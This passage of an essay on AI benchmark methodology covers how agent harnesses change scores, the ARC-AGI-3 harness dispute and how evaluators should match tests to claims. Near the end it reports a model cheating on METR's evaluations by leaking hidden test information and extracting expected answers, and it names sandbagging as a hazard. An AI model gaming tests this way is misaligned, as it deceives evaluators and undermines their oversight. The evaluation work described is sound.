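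A simple harness can be a strong baseline. Mini-SWE-agent is about as simple as an agent harness can be, and it kept up with Claude Code. When a baseline is weak, the cause is often the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A comparison that used the minimal adapter would have shown a large harness effect, though most of it would have come from a few pages of adapter code.

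Longer tasks give the harness more opportunities to help or hurt. In Starace's study, Opus's results differed between harnesses by 3 points on easy questions and 28 on harder ones. The very large differences on LOCA-Bench come from tasks that strain the model's context, where the harness's handling of memory should matter most. Mini-SWE-agent has no way of condensing its history, but this did little harm in Liu and Han's tests. Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context on some of the 45 hardest tasks, but it also failed most of those in the other harnesses.

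The result can depend almost entirely on which models are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, citing their crossed experiment on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times that due to the model.

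But they picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the variance between models was bound to be small. Their weakest harness had no retries, no context compression and no checking, which made the variance between harnesses large. They restrict their thesis to models of similar ability and don't claim that the ratio is universal. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. If the three models were equal and luck alone set their order, we would expect 4.5 reversals, so this is weak evidence of an interaction between model and harness.

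Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analyzed more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%. However, their models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120B) differ greatly in ability, while their two harnesses were both simple loops. Testing dissimilar models with similar harnesses will make the harness look unimportant, and doing the reverse will make it look decisive. Each study's percentages are therefore correct for the models and harnesses it tested, but an evaluator can't use them to correct a score from a different setup.

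Small samples exaggerate the gap between the best and worst harness because chance tends to widen it. For a rough estimate based on Liu and Han's repeat runs, suppose outcomes on 13% of 45 tasks change from run to run. The difference between two identical set-ups then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.13/45}$, or 5.4 points. If four identical harnesses were each run once, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 8 points on average. Many published harness effects are no larger than this. Small studies can also miss real effects. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

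Luck can't plausibly explain the largest effects, such as the 63 points that MiniMax gained on LOCA-Bench over 300 attempts or the 32-point difference between its best and worst harness on SWE-bench. The evidence suggests that two competent harnesses usually give a model similar scores on ordinary programming tasks, but that some pairings of model and harness do unusually badly or unusually well. Nobody can yet predict which pairings those are, so it is risky to conclude from a single harness that a model can't do something.

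The last source of disagreement is tuning. A developer who adjusts a harness based on its score on one benchmark will end up with one that suits that benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an automated method that repeatedly rewrote a harness and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised harnesses in HAL may be overfitted in this way and might do worse on other tasks. METR's comparison carries less of this risk because nobody had built Claude Code or Codex for its task suite.

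Developers can also tune the model to the harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on examples from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another, while the untrained versions varied far less. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training raised the same model's score by 0.6 points in one harness and 22.6 in another. After such training, the advantage of pairing that model with that harness is stored partly in the model's weights. A crossed experiment can still measure the interaction effect, but it can't determine how much of that effect is due to the model and how much to the harness.

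## When a harness's help counts as the model's own ability

A crossed experiment can measure how many points a harness adds. Whether the model deserves credit for those points depends on what the harness supplied. ARC-AGI-3, the set of visual games with no instructions, is a good case because its organisers and OpenAI disagreed about this in public, and the organisers then tested one model both ways.

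### The launch in March 2026

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, launched it with 25 public games. The nonprofit reserves 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their APIs and 55 fully private games for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included only games that at least two of them completed.

ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that people can complete every game, but a typical person doesn't complete them all. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

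The official test used very little software and gave the model no tools. In a prompt of a few sentences, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could use the reply to keep notes. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, calls this testing without a harness, although a program still has to show the model each frame and determine how much of the past the model sees. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release, 0.50%.

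### Why ARC Prize excluded special harnesses

ARC Prize wanted to measure the model, not the human intelligence built into a system for playing ARC-AGI-3 games. A harness can contain the solutions. To show this, ARC Prize released one that replays human moves, apparently the "Human Intelligence Harness" that its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3% on the public games. A harness can also contain general strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games, written by someone who has studied them. Solutions and strategies both raise the score without making the model better at learning an unfamiliar game.

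The paper backs this policy with an experiment. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three games, then ran those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model search its record of past moves with code. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

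The example doesn't support that conclusion. The builders worked from three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 was apparently as new to them as BP35. If so, the 97.1% shows a harness helping on an unseen game, and the two results together show only that it helped on some new games and not on others.

The leaderboard also suggests that the harness worked on unfamiliar games. It lists a search-and-code harness by the same four Duke researchers, dated 13 March 2026, at 50.2% over all 25 public games. Even if that harness scored 100% on the three familiar games, it would have averaged at least about 43% on the other 22, when models in the official test scored below 1%. The score is self-reported, and the builders may have seen more games by then. Still, the replay harness is much better evidence for ARC Prize's policy than this experiment.

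The first public argument came on launch day, when the AI company Symbolica reported 36.08% on the public games with Opus 4.6 in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, called Symbolica's harness "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and linked to its prompts in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News thread started by lairv. Someone who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's software replied that instructions for using the tools belong in any harness. Both had a point, since the harness combined general software with text written specifically for these games.

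### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI then reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own harness, with retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with Opus 5's 30.2%.

That comparison mixes two sets of games, since official scores come from the semi-private games and OpenAI used the public ones. The right baseline is 13.3%, which OpenAI got by running the official harness on the public games. From that baseline, the two settings multiplied the score by 2.9. Using 7.8% as the baseline would give a multiplier of 4.9.

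There is also no simple way to convert a score from one set to the other. The benchmark's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games.

ARC Prize responded that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reports that the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API, without features that Anthropic's API already offered. If it had, the uniform procedure would have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

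In his reply, Chollet still ruled out harnesses that were made to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge about its format. He accepted general API settings if they hadn't been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all API users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company uses its own settings, but accepted it as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

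ARC Prize now reports two conditions under separate labels. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model keeps only what it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company designed for its own models. In both conditions, tools such as code execution are off unless ARC Prize declares them. It rules out web search because a search could leak the private games.

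### GPT-6 Astra in both conditions

The first model with published scores in both conditions was GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
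| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in each condition and come from different reasoning settings. When both conditions use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. The Adapter runs cost less at every setting.

In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with private reasoning loses most of its thinking after each move. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, and each figure comes from a single run.

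The Adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra itself must be able to work out the rules of nearly all of them. The Standard score also depends on a second skill, choosing what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should manage under those conditions, and note-taking is reasonable to test. But 62.7% is far below the limit of Astra's ability to learn new games.

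ARC Prize also tries to give people and AI systems the same test. Its human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier. A model that loses its private reasoning after every action is more like a person with severe amnesia who must rely on written notes. The Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect than the Standard harness.

### How much of the Adapter's help is special to the provider

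If most of the gain came from features that only one company offers, ARC Prize could never give all models equal help. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) looked for the source of the gain by changing one component at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games.

| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | No | 9.2 |
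| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

The first row approximates the Standard harness, and the last is the Provider Adapter. Summaries and notes, which any company's model can use, were enough to close 86% of the gap between the two. A shared harness with better memory could therefore remove much of the parity issue that Chollet described.

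These figures are rough. Lencevicius counted one run per game in each configuration, and chose games on which the Adapter was known to help. Two runs of the same game in the first configuration scored 58 and 18. Counting the other of two runs for one game would raise the 36.3 in the third row to 49.7.

A larger experiment in the same paper shows why deleting history can hide an ability. Lencevicius gave GPT-6 Luna, a cheap reasoning model, 200 short tasks that each required a fact from an earlier step, with ten possible answers. The model got all 200 right with the full history, and also with the old turns deleted if it could look the fact up again. When it couldn't, it got only 15 right, about what guessing would give. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model often can't look up a conclusion it reached 50 moves ago.

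### General-purpose harnesses from outside

Other teams got very high scores on the public games without using a provider's memory features as their main tool.

| Harness | Best score on the public games | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| AVO | 100% | A coding agent from NVIDIA with lasting memory and a supervisor |
| Tycho | 100% | Tools for building and testing a program that imitates the game |
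| PRO-LONG | 97.4% (better of two runs) | A complete log of the game that the model can search with code |
| Prime Agent | 95.5% | A lasting Python session, copies of the model as helpers, stored memories and skills |
| OpenClaw | 5.2% | A general agent harness with memory and code execution, adapted by ARC Prize |

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, describe their harness as general software for long tasks, and they also used it to write code and speed up the training of a small language model. They report in the abstract that it raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%, but the 30% is a published result from a different set-up. In their own runs of Claude Code and Codex on the games, both scored below the figures Anthropic and OpenAI had published. They therefore use the published figures for comparison, and acknowledge that these don't isolate the harness's effect.

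NVIDIA gives the same warning about AVO, with which Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. ARC Prize's figure of about 30% for that model came from a different reasoning setting and evaluation set-up, so AVO can't be credited with the whole gap of about 70 points.

The Duke researchers from ARC Prize's early experiment made a cleaner comparison in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran the same coding agent with and without the log, and the log added 15.7 to 21.0 points for the three models tested. Their prompt has about 30 lines, while a rival harness uses about 600 to tell the model how to write and update a simulator of the game.

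OpenClaw's low score, from May 2026, shows that memory and code tools don't guarantee success. The leaderboard doesn't name the model, so a weak model may explain the score.

Scores on the public games no longer separate the best systems. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) reran their study with four recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Every combination of model and set-up averaged at least 98.68%, even without a simulator of the game. One model reached 100% for about \$31, compared with \$2,986 for Opus 5 less than four months earlier. The games have been public since March, so they may also have appeared in newer models' training data.

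### Five possible criteria

In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet gives three criteria for crediting the model with a score: the harness should be general, contain no knowledge of the answers, and be available to ordinary users. ARC Prize's experiment with the Duke harness suggests a fourth, that the gain should carry over to tasks the builders hadn't seen. Chollet's comment in the Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* that an AGI that needs a harness "can make its own" suggests a fifth, that the model should be able to make the harness itself.

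A harness's generality is difficult to judge because some part of every harness has to connect to the task. AVO came from work on making graphics-processor code faster, but NVIDIA took several ideas for its game interface from VISTA, a harness for ARC-AGI-3. Prime Agent's prompt for the games is adapted from PRO-LONG's. A general tool can also reveal the answer, as web search does when the answer key is online. Specialised parts don't always help. Tufa Labs, which won a prize for its harness in the benchmark's competition, found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*.

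Whether ordinary users can get a harness has little to do with how much the model contributed to the score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that developers already use the same software in their products. That matters to customers, and it makes it less likely that the harness was built only to win a benchmark. But the model would have contributed just as much to the score if the company had kept the software secret.

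Transfer is the most useful of the five because an evaluator can measure it. The replay harness would fail at once on a new game. PRO-LONG passes a demanding version of the test. Its log also raised scores in NetHack, a dungeon game with very different rules, to as much as 2.2 times those of the plain coding agent. Retained reasoning passes too, since it helped MiniMax's model on benchmarks unrelated to ARC-AGI-3.

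### Trying the criteria on hard cases

The table applies all five criteria to some harder cases.

| Help | General | No answers | Available | Transfers | The model's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A replay of human moves | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A prompt with the solution method | No | Partly | Yes | To similar puzzles | No |
| A chess engine | Only within chess | Yes | Yes | To any chess position | No |
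| Tools the model builds during the task | Yes | Yes | With code execution | Sometimes | Yes |
| A person's notebook, blank at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retained reasoning and summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The content, but not the software |

A model that is given the solution method in its prompt loses credit only for finding the method. Apple gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and if they had solved the large puzzles, they would have earned full credit for executing it. In ARC-AGI-3, finding the rules is a large part of the test, so even a one-line hint that yellow squares restart the level would give away something the model is supposed to discover.

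The chess engine is the hardest case. Suppose a language model passes each position to a free chess engine and plays the move it returns. The engine stores no answers to the games in the test, anyone can download it, and it works on new positions, so it meets the three criteria that are easiest to check. The model and engine together would beat any human, but the model shouldn't get credit for the chess, because it may know little more about the game than how to write down a move.

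The criteria miss this because none of them requires comparing what the harness supplies with what the test is meant to measure. An evaluator can check for the problem by putting a much weaker model in the same harness. With the chess engine, the weaker model would play just as well if it could copy moves correctly, and the replay harness needs no model at all.

The Provider Adapter passes this check. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 9 of the 25 public games with its own company's adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the same games with its reasoning retained, and Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games with its adapter. The games and adapters differ, so these results aren't exactly comparable, but an adapter clearly doesn't produce a high score by itself.

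What counts as the model's own ability also depends on how the claim describes the task. If the task is to write a commentary on a chess match, calling an engine to check the moves is good judgement, and the commentary counts as the model's own work.

Tools that the model builds for itself come closest to what Chollet had in mind. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then a second with rules for combat and a third that accounted for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Nobody had given it these programs, so Astra deserves credit for designing them as well as using them.

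However, it earned that credit as a model with code execution. The human testers had no way to run code, and ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The idea of building something may also have come from the harness. Lehmann and colleagues found that the Claude models they tested didn't build a simulator of the game unprompted, but used fewer actions when the harness automatically started repairs to a simulator. In that set-up, the model writes the program, but the decision to write one comes from the harness.

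It also matters when the model did the work. In Karten's *Continual Harness*, the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays. If it keeps those skills from one game to the next, its score on the tenth game partly reflects practice on the first nine. The model did that practice itself, but the score no longer shows how well it handles its first unfamiliar game. A model that spent a week writing a chess engine would have shown great skill at programming, but like a human programmer who did the same, it could still be a poor chess player.

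The notebook looks like the easiest case. A person who uses their own notes to solve a puzzle has still solved it themselves, unlike someone who copies the solution from a friend's notebook. The difference is where the content came from, since a notebook only stores it. So a model should get credit for what it does with its own saved reasoning. A summary is slightly different if another model writes it, because the second model may add a conclusion that the first had missed.

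These cases suggest that a model deserves credit for a result if the harness supplies none of the skill under test, a weaker model in the same harness does clearly worse, and the gain carries over to tasks that the harness's builders hadn't seen. By this rule, Astra deserves credit for its 99.9%, while credit for the replay harness's 95.3% goes to the people whose moves it copies. The scores of 95% to 100% from outside harnesses fall in between, because the builders had access to the public games and the models may have too.

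### The case for judging only the whole system

Some developers think that asking whether the model or its harness deserves credit is a distraction. NVIDIA argues that long-horizon capability "is a property of the full system", since memory determines what information is kept and tools determine which actions are possible. A customer who needs a program fixed, or a company whose network is under attack, is dealing with the complete system, so it makes no difference to them which part was responsible for the result.

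What counts as part of the model is also partly a commercial decision. ARC Prize acknowledges in its paper that a company could run its own tools behind its API, where testers can't see them. In the launch discussion, one commenter asked why a Python interpreter should be forbidden in the harness but acceptable behind the API. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to move into the companies' own harnesses and then into their models, as with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique before OpenAI built it into its o1 model. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user criticizes the ban on harnesses by likening it to a ban on step-by-step reasoning in the first ARC benchmark.

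These arguments are right about products and harm. If a freely available harness makes a model dangerous, it would be foolish to ignore the danger just because the added ability comes from the harness. Astra's two scores are also equally valid, each for the system that produced it.

But these tests are still needed when judging the whole system. The replay harness is also a complete system, and its 95.3% score is accurate, but it would be useless on a game nobody has recorded. Even someone who cares only about whole systems needs to know whether a score carries over to new tasks, and has to look inside the system to find out.

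People also use models outside the systems they were tested in. A developer sells one model to thousands of customers, who put it into harnesses the developer has never seen, and some of those harnesses will be better than any available at release. The developer needs to know what the model would contribute to them, and a score for one complete system can't show that, however realistic the system is.

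## Matching the test to the claim

"Model X can find authentication bugs" could answer several questions. A government office may ask because it worries about attackers, who will use whatever harness works best. A software company may be choosing between Model X and Model Y. A bank about to buy a security tool that runs on Model X may want to know whether its programmers will fix more bugs with it. These people need different tests, and a correct answer for one of them can mislead another.

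### From the claim to the wording of the result

An evaluator can get from the question to a defensible answer in five steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence, along with the decision that depends on it.
2. Name the layer it refers to: the model, the model in a stated configuration, the product, or people using the product.
3. Choose a harness and a budget that fit that layer.
4. Check that the score is valid, which means that it reflects the ability in the claim and not a leaked answer, a refusal or a faulty test.
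5. Word the result no more broadly than the test allows.

To identify which layer a claim is about, it helps to ask what could change without making the claim false. The government office's claim is about the model, because it should hold even if the harness changes, since attackers can write their own. The bank's claim is about the vendor's tool, which includes the harness, so the bank needs a new test if the vendor replaces the harness.

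Evaluators need to choose the claim before they run the test, because once they have a score they may be tempted to pick whichever claim it supports. Government guidance also starts with the claim. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft tells evaluators to document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or is a proxy for it. For example, a multiple-choice exam on computer security is only a proxy for the ability to find bugs.

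In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* adds that evaluators should define the ability precisely and list what the definition leaves out. It covers only automated tests of models, not tests of agents, tests of safeguards or trials with users.

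### What each kind of claim needs

| Claim | Harness | Budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the most Model X can do | The strongest credible one | Several sizes, up to the largest the claim covers | None needed |
| Model X is better than Model Y | One standardized harness, or several fixed in advance | The same for both models | Model Y on the same tasks with the same scorer |
| The product works this well | The product as shipped | The limits a customer would have | The customer's current tool, if the claim is about improvement |
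| People do better with the product | The product as shipped, with real users operating it | The time users would really have | A control group without the product |

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers claims about a model's maximum capability and about which model is better. It also has a category for how well safeguards resist attack, but no separate category for ordinary product performance or for users.

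To find the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends testing it with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. The harness can give the model a great deal of help with memory, but it can't contain the answers. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction. An evaluator who left compaction out would have understated its capability. OpenAI calls this kind of avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

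The evaluator also needs to test the model at more than one token budget. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks with 1 million tokens, 35% with 10 million and 50% with 100 million. The score is still rising by 15 points with each tenfold increase, so the report can give 50% only as a lower bound. If the last figure were 36%, more tokens would probably add little in this harness, though a better harness might still raise the score. The largest budget should match what the people in the claim could spend. A claim about what a petty criminal could do with \$500 doesn't need a test that costs \$50,000 per attempt.

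How a test should treat refusals depends on the claim. If a model refuses a task, the scorer records a zero, even if the model could have done it. For this reason, METR had access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one for its evaluation. A test of the product should count refusals, because customers will get them too.

A claim that one model is better than another requires testing both with the same tasks, scoring and budget. The International Network distinguishes grading answers from generating them. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers the same way, but how far they standardize prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

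Companies often publish tables that look like controlled comparisons but aren't. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) examined the tables from four model launches in one week of September 2026. Google and Meta combined their own test results with scores from rivals' announcements and public leaderboards, and OpenAI apparently did the same. Copying a published score is fine if the set-ups match, but a company may test its new model in the latest harness at the highest reasoning setting and use an old or low-effort score for its competitor.

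The same model's score can differ widely between these tables. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus 5 led in both tables, even though the scores in Meta's were roughly double. A reader who compared Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 with Meta's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost 20 points ahead.

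To test a claim about a product, the evaluator should leave the default prompts, safeguards and limits alone and record the version and date. But Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best current systems can do. Evaluators with that goal may raise the token limit or add a prompt telling the model not to give up early. These changes would spoil a test of what customers get, unless customers usually make them too.

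What people achieve with a product takes a trial with users, since people may do far worse with a chatbot than the chatbot does alone, as the Oxford trial of medical advice found. Researchers call the improvement over what people could do without the AI "uplift". Official advice on measuring it is still at an early stage. On 24 November 2026 NIST released a first draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" apparently stands for super intelligence.)

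### Standardized or tuned

A standardized harness tests every model under the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. In SEAL, the benchmark's standardized harness, the top six models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. The leader, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code. That gain of 9.5 points was almost twice the gap between first and sixth place, and the standardized test couldn't show how much the other five models would have gained from their own harnesses.

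Epoch AI warns that tuning the harness for each model risks hill-climbing on the evaluation, which means making one change after another and keeping whatever raises the score. Much of the increase can be luck. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and an engineer tries ten prompts that make no difference. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of the ten will average about 61%. On similar new tasks, the winning prompt would average 50%.

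Evaluators can avoid this error by tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others. The International Network considers failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests a three-way split. The evaluator explores with two to five tasks, tunes on 70% to 80% of the available tasks, and saves 20% to 30% for a single final test, without looking at the final set while tuning.

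The split works poorly for small benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4 has 63 tasks, which would leave 13 to 19 for the final test, so one task would move the score by 5 to 8 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. With a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on other tasks of the same kind and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

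METR's procedure for measuring time horizons combines both approaches. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a suitable harness from a short list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Each model gets a harness that suits it, chosen without using the final tasks.

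Zhang, Xu and colleagues object to relying on standardization alone. They accept a test in one fully described harness, but its ranking holds only for that harness. Their alternative is a crossed experiment with at least two models and two harnesses, in which the evaluator reports how often the ranking reverses. They also recommend a statistic called partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

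Each $SS$ is a sum of squares, a measure of variation. The statistic compares the variation due to the interaction with the variation that neither the main effects nor the interaction explains.

This number can make a large effect look trivial. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, but the statistic is only about 0.04 if every task counts as one observation. It is so small because the variation among individual passes and failures is much larger than the interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that rankings can flip when the statistic is small and stay the same when it is large. A reader learns more from the change in the gap, in points, with its margin of error.

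These sources agree on more than the argument over standardization suggests. OpenAI and Epoch AI both recommend a standardized harness for comparing models and a stronger one for finding out what the best systems can do, but they differ over what the main danger is. OpenAI would ideally optimize a harness for every task and system, and rejects this only because it is impractical, while Epoch AI sees customization for each model as a source of bias. The International Network allows tuning, provided the evaluator keeps the final tasks separate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues care more about whether readers can find out which harness was used than about which one the evaluator picks.

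The most convincing way to test which of two models is better is to compare them in one or more standardized harnesses, then again in harnesses tuned for each model. Both models should get the same amount of tuning, done on separate tasks. If the same model wins every time by more than the noise, "Model X is better at these tasks" is a fair summary. If the winner changes, the evaluator has to name the harness when reporting the result. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5 by 30 points in PI, but when each model ran in its better harness, their scores differed by only two tasks out of 63.

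Equal tuning is still hard to arrange. Two weeks of work on each model won't tune them equally well if the engineer has used one of them for a year, or if only one developer supplies detailed instructions. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Such help makes the result a better estimate of the model's limit, but a comparison is less fair if only one company provides it.

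### Codex as a floor

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" when they test its models' capabilities. It wants them to run at least a baseline in the harness users are likely to rely on, instead of testing only through a stripped-down interface.

It is reasonable for a developer to ask that its model be tested with a better harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a minimal harness deleted GPT-6 Astra's reasoning after every move, which hid much of what the model could do. The request isn't simply self-serving, because a better harness makes a model more worrying to safety evaluators as well as more attractive to customers.

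The floor applies only to the evaluator's effort, though, so a score in Codex may still be well below the model's limit. GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex in the crossed experiment by Li and colleagues, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own harnesses. An evaluator who wants to claim that a score is the most the model can do therefore has to try other harnesses too.

OpenAI also suggests using Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies, but this is harder to defend. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but it comes from one of the companies being compared. It can also understate or overstate a model's capability. In the *When Agents Fail* experiment, a comparison that used only Codex would have made MiniMax M3 look weak on SWE-bench and outstanding on LOCA-Bench.

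### How scoring can undo a claim

A well-chosen harness doesn't help if the scorer gives credit for the wrong thing. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded cheating. With GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was so severe that METR could not produce an estimate it trusted.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested in its ReAct harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon at 50% reliability under three rules:

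| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success, $p$, to the time $t$ that a task takes a human expert. In simplified form, with $t$ in hours,

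$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t,$$

and the time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is 50%, or $2^{a/b}$ hours. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these two points gives a time horizon of about 13 hours. If cheating raises the success rate on the 16-hour tasks to 75%, the curve becomes much flatter and crosses 50% only at 256 hours. The suite has few tasks anywhere near that long, so the figure is an extrapolation. METR warns that all its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

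All three rules measure ability imperfectly. If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, so the estimate may be too low. Undetected cheating raises the estimate. If reviewers discard the attempts, the remaining tasks may be the ones with no loophole, or the ones the model found easy enough to do honestly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding left no data on several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. If cheating counts as success, the score mixes skill at the task with skill at exploiting flaws in the test.

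METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so its time-horizon test contributed little to the conclusion.

A better solution is to repair the task and run it again. NIST advises evaluators to close loopholes, put clear rules in the prompt and review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools when there are too many to read. It also recommends that each benchmark specify what agents may do, since otherwise one evaluator may accept a shortcut that another counts as cheating. METR believes that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends on the test setup as well as the model.

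METR's checks take a lot of work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review them all before METR settles the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in a day.

OpenAI wants every report to address five hazards. Two of them, cheating and leaked answers, usually raise a score. The other three, refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), usually lower it. An evaluator with limited time should look hardest for whatever would make the claim false. That means cheating and leaked answers if the claim is that the model can do something, and refusals, broken tasks and signs of sandbagging if the claim is that it can't. When comparing two models, the worst problem is a hazard that affects one more than the other, such as a loophole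 that only one of them exploits.

### Three headlines, rewritten

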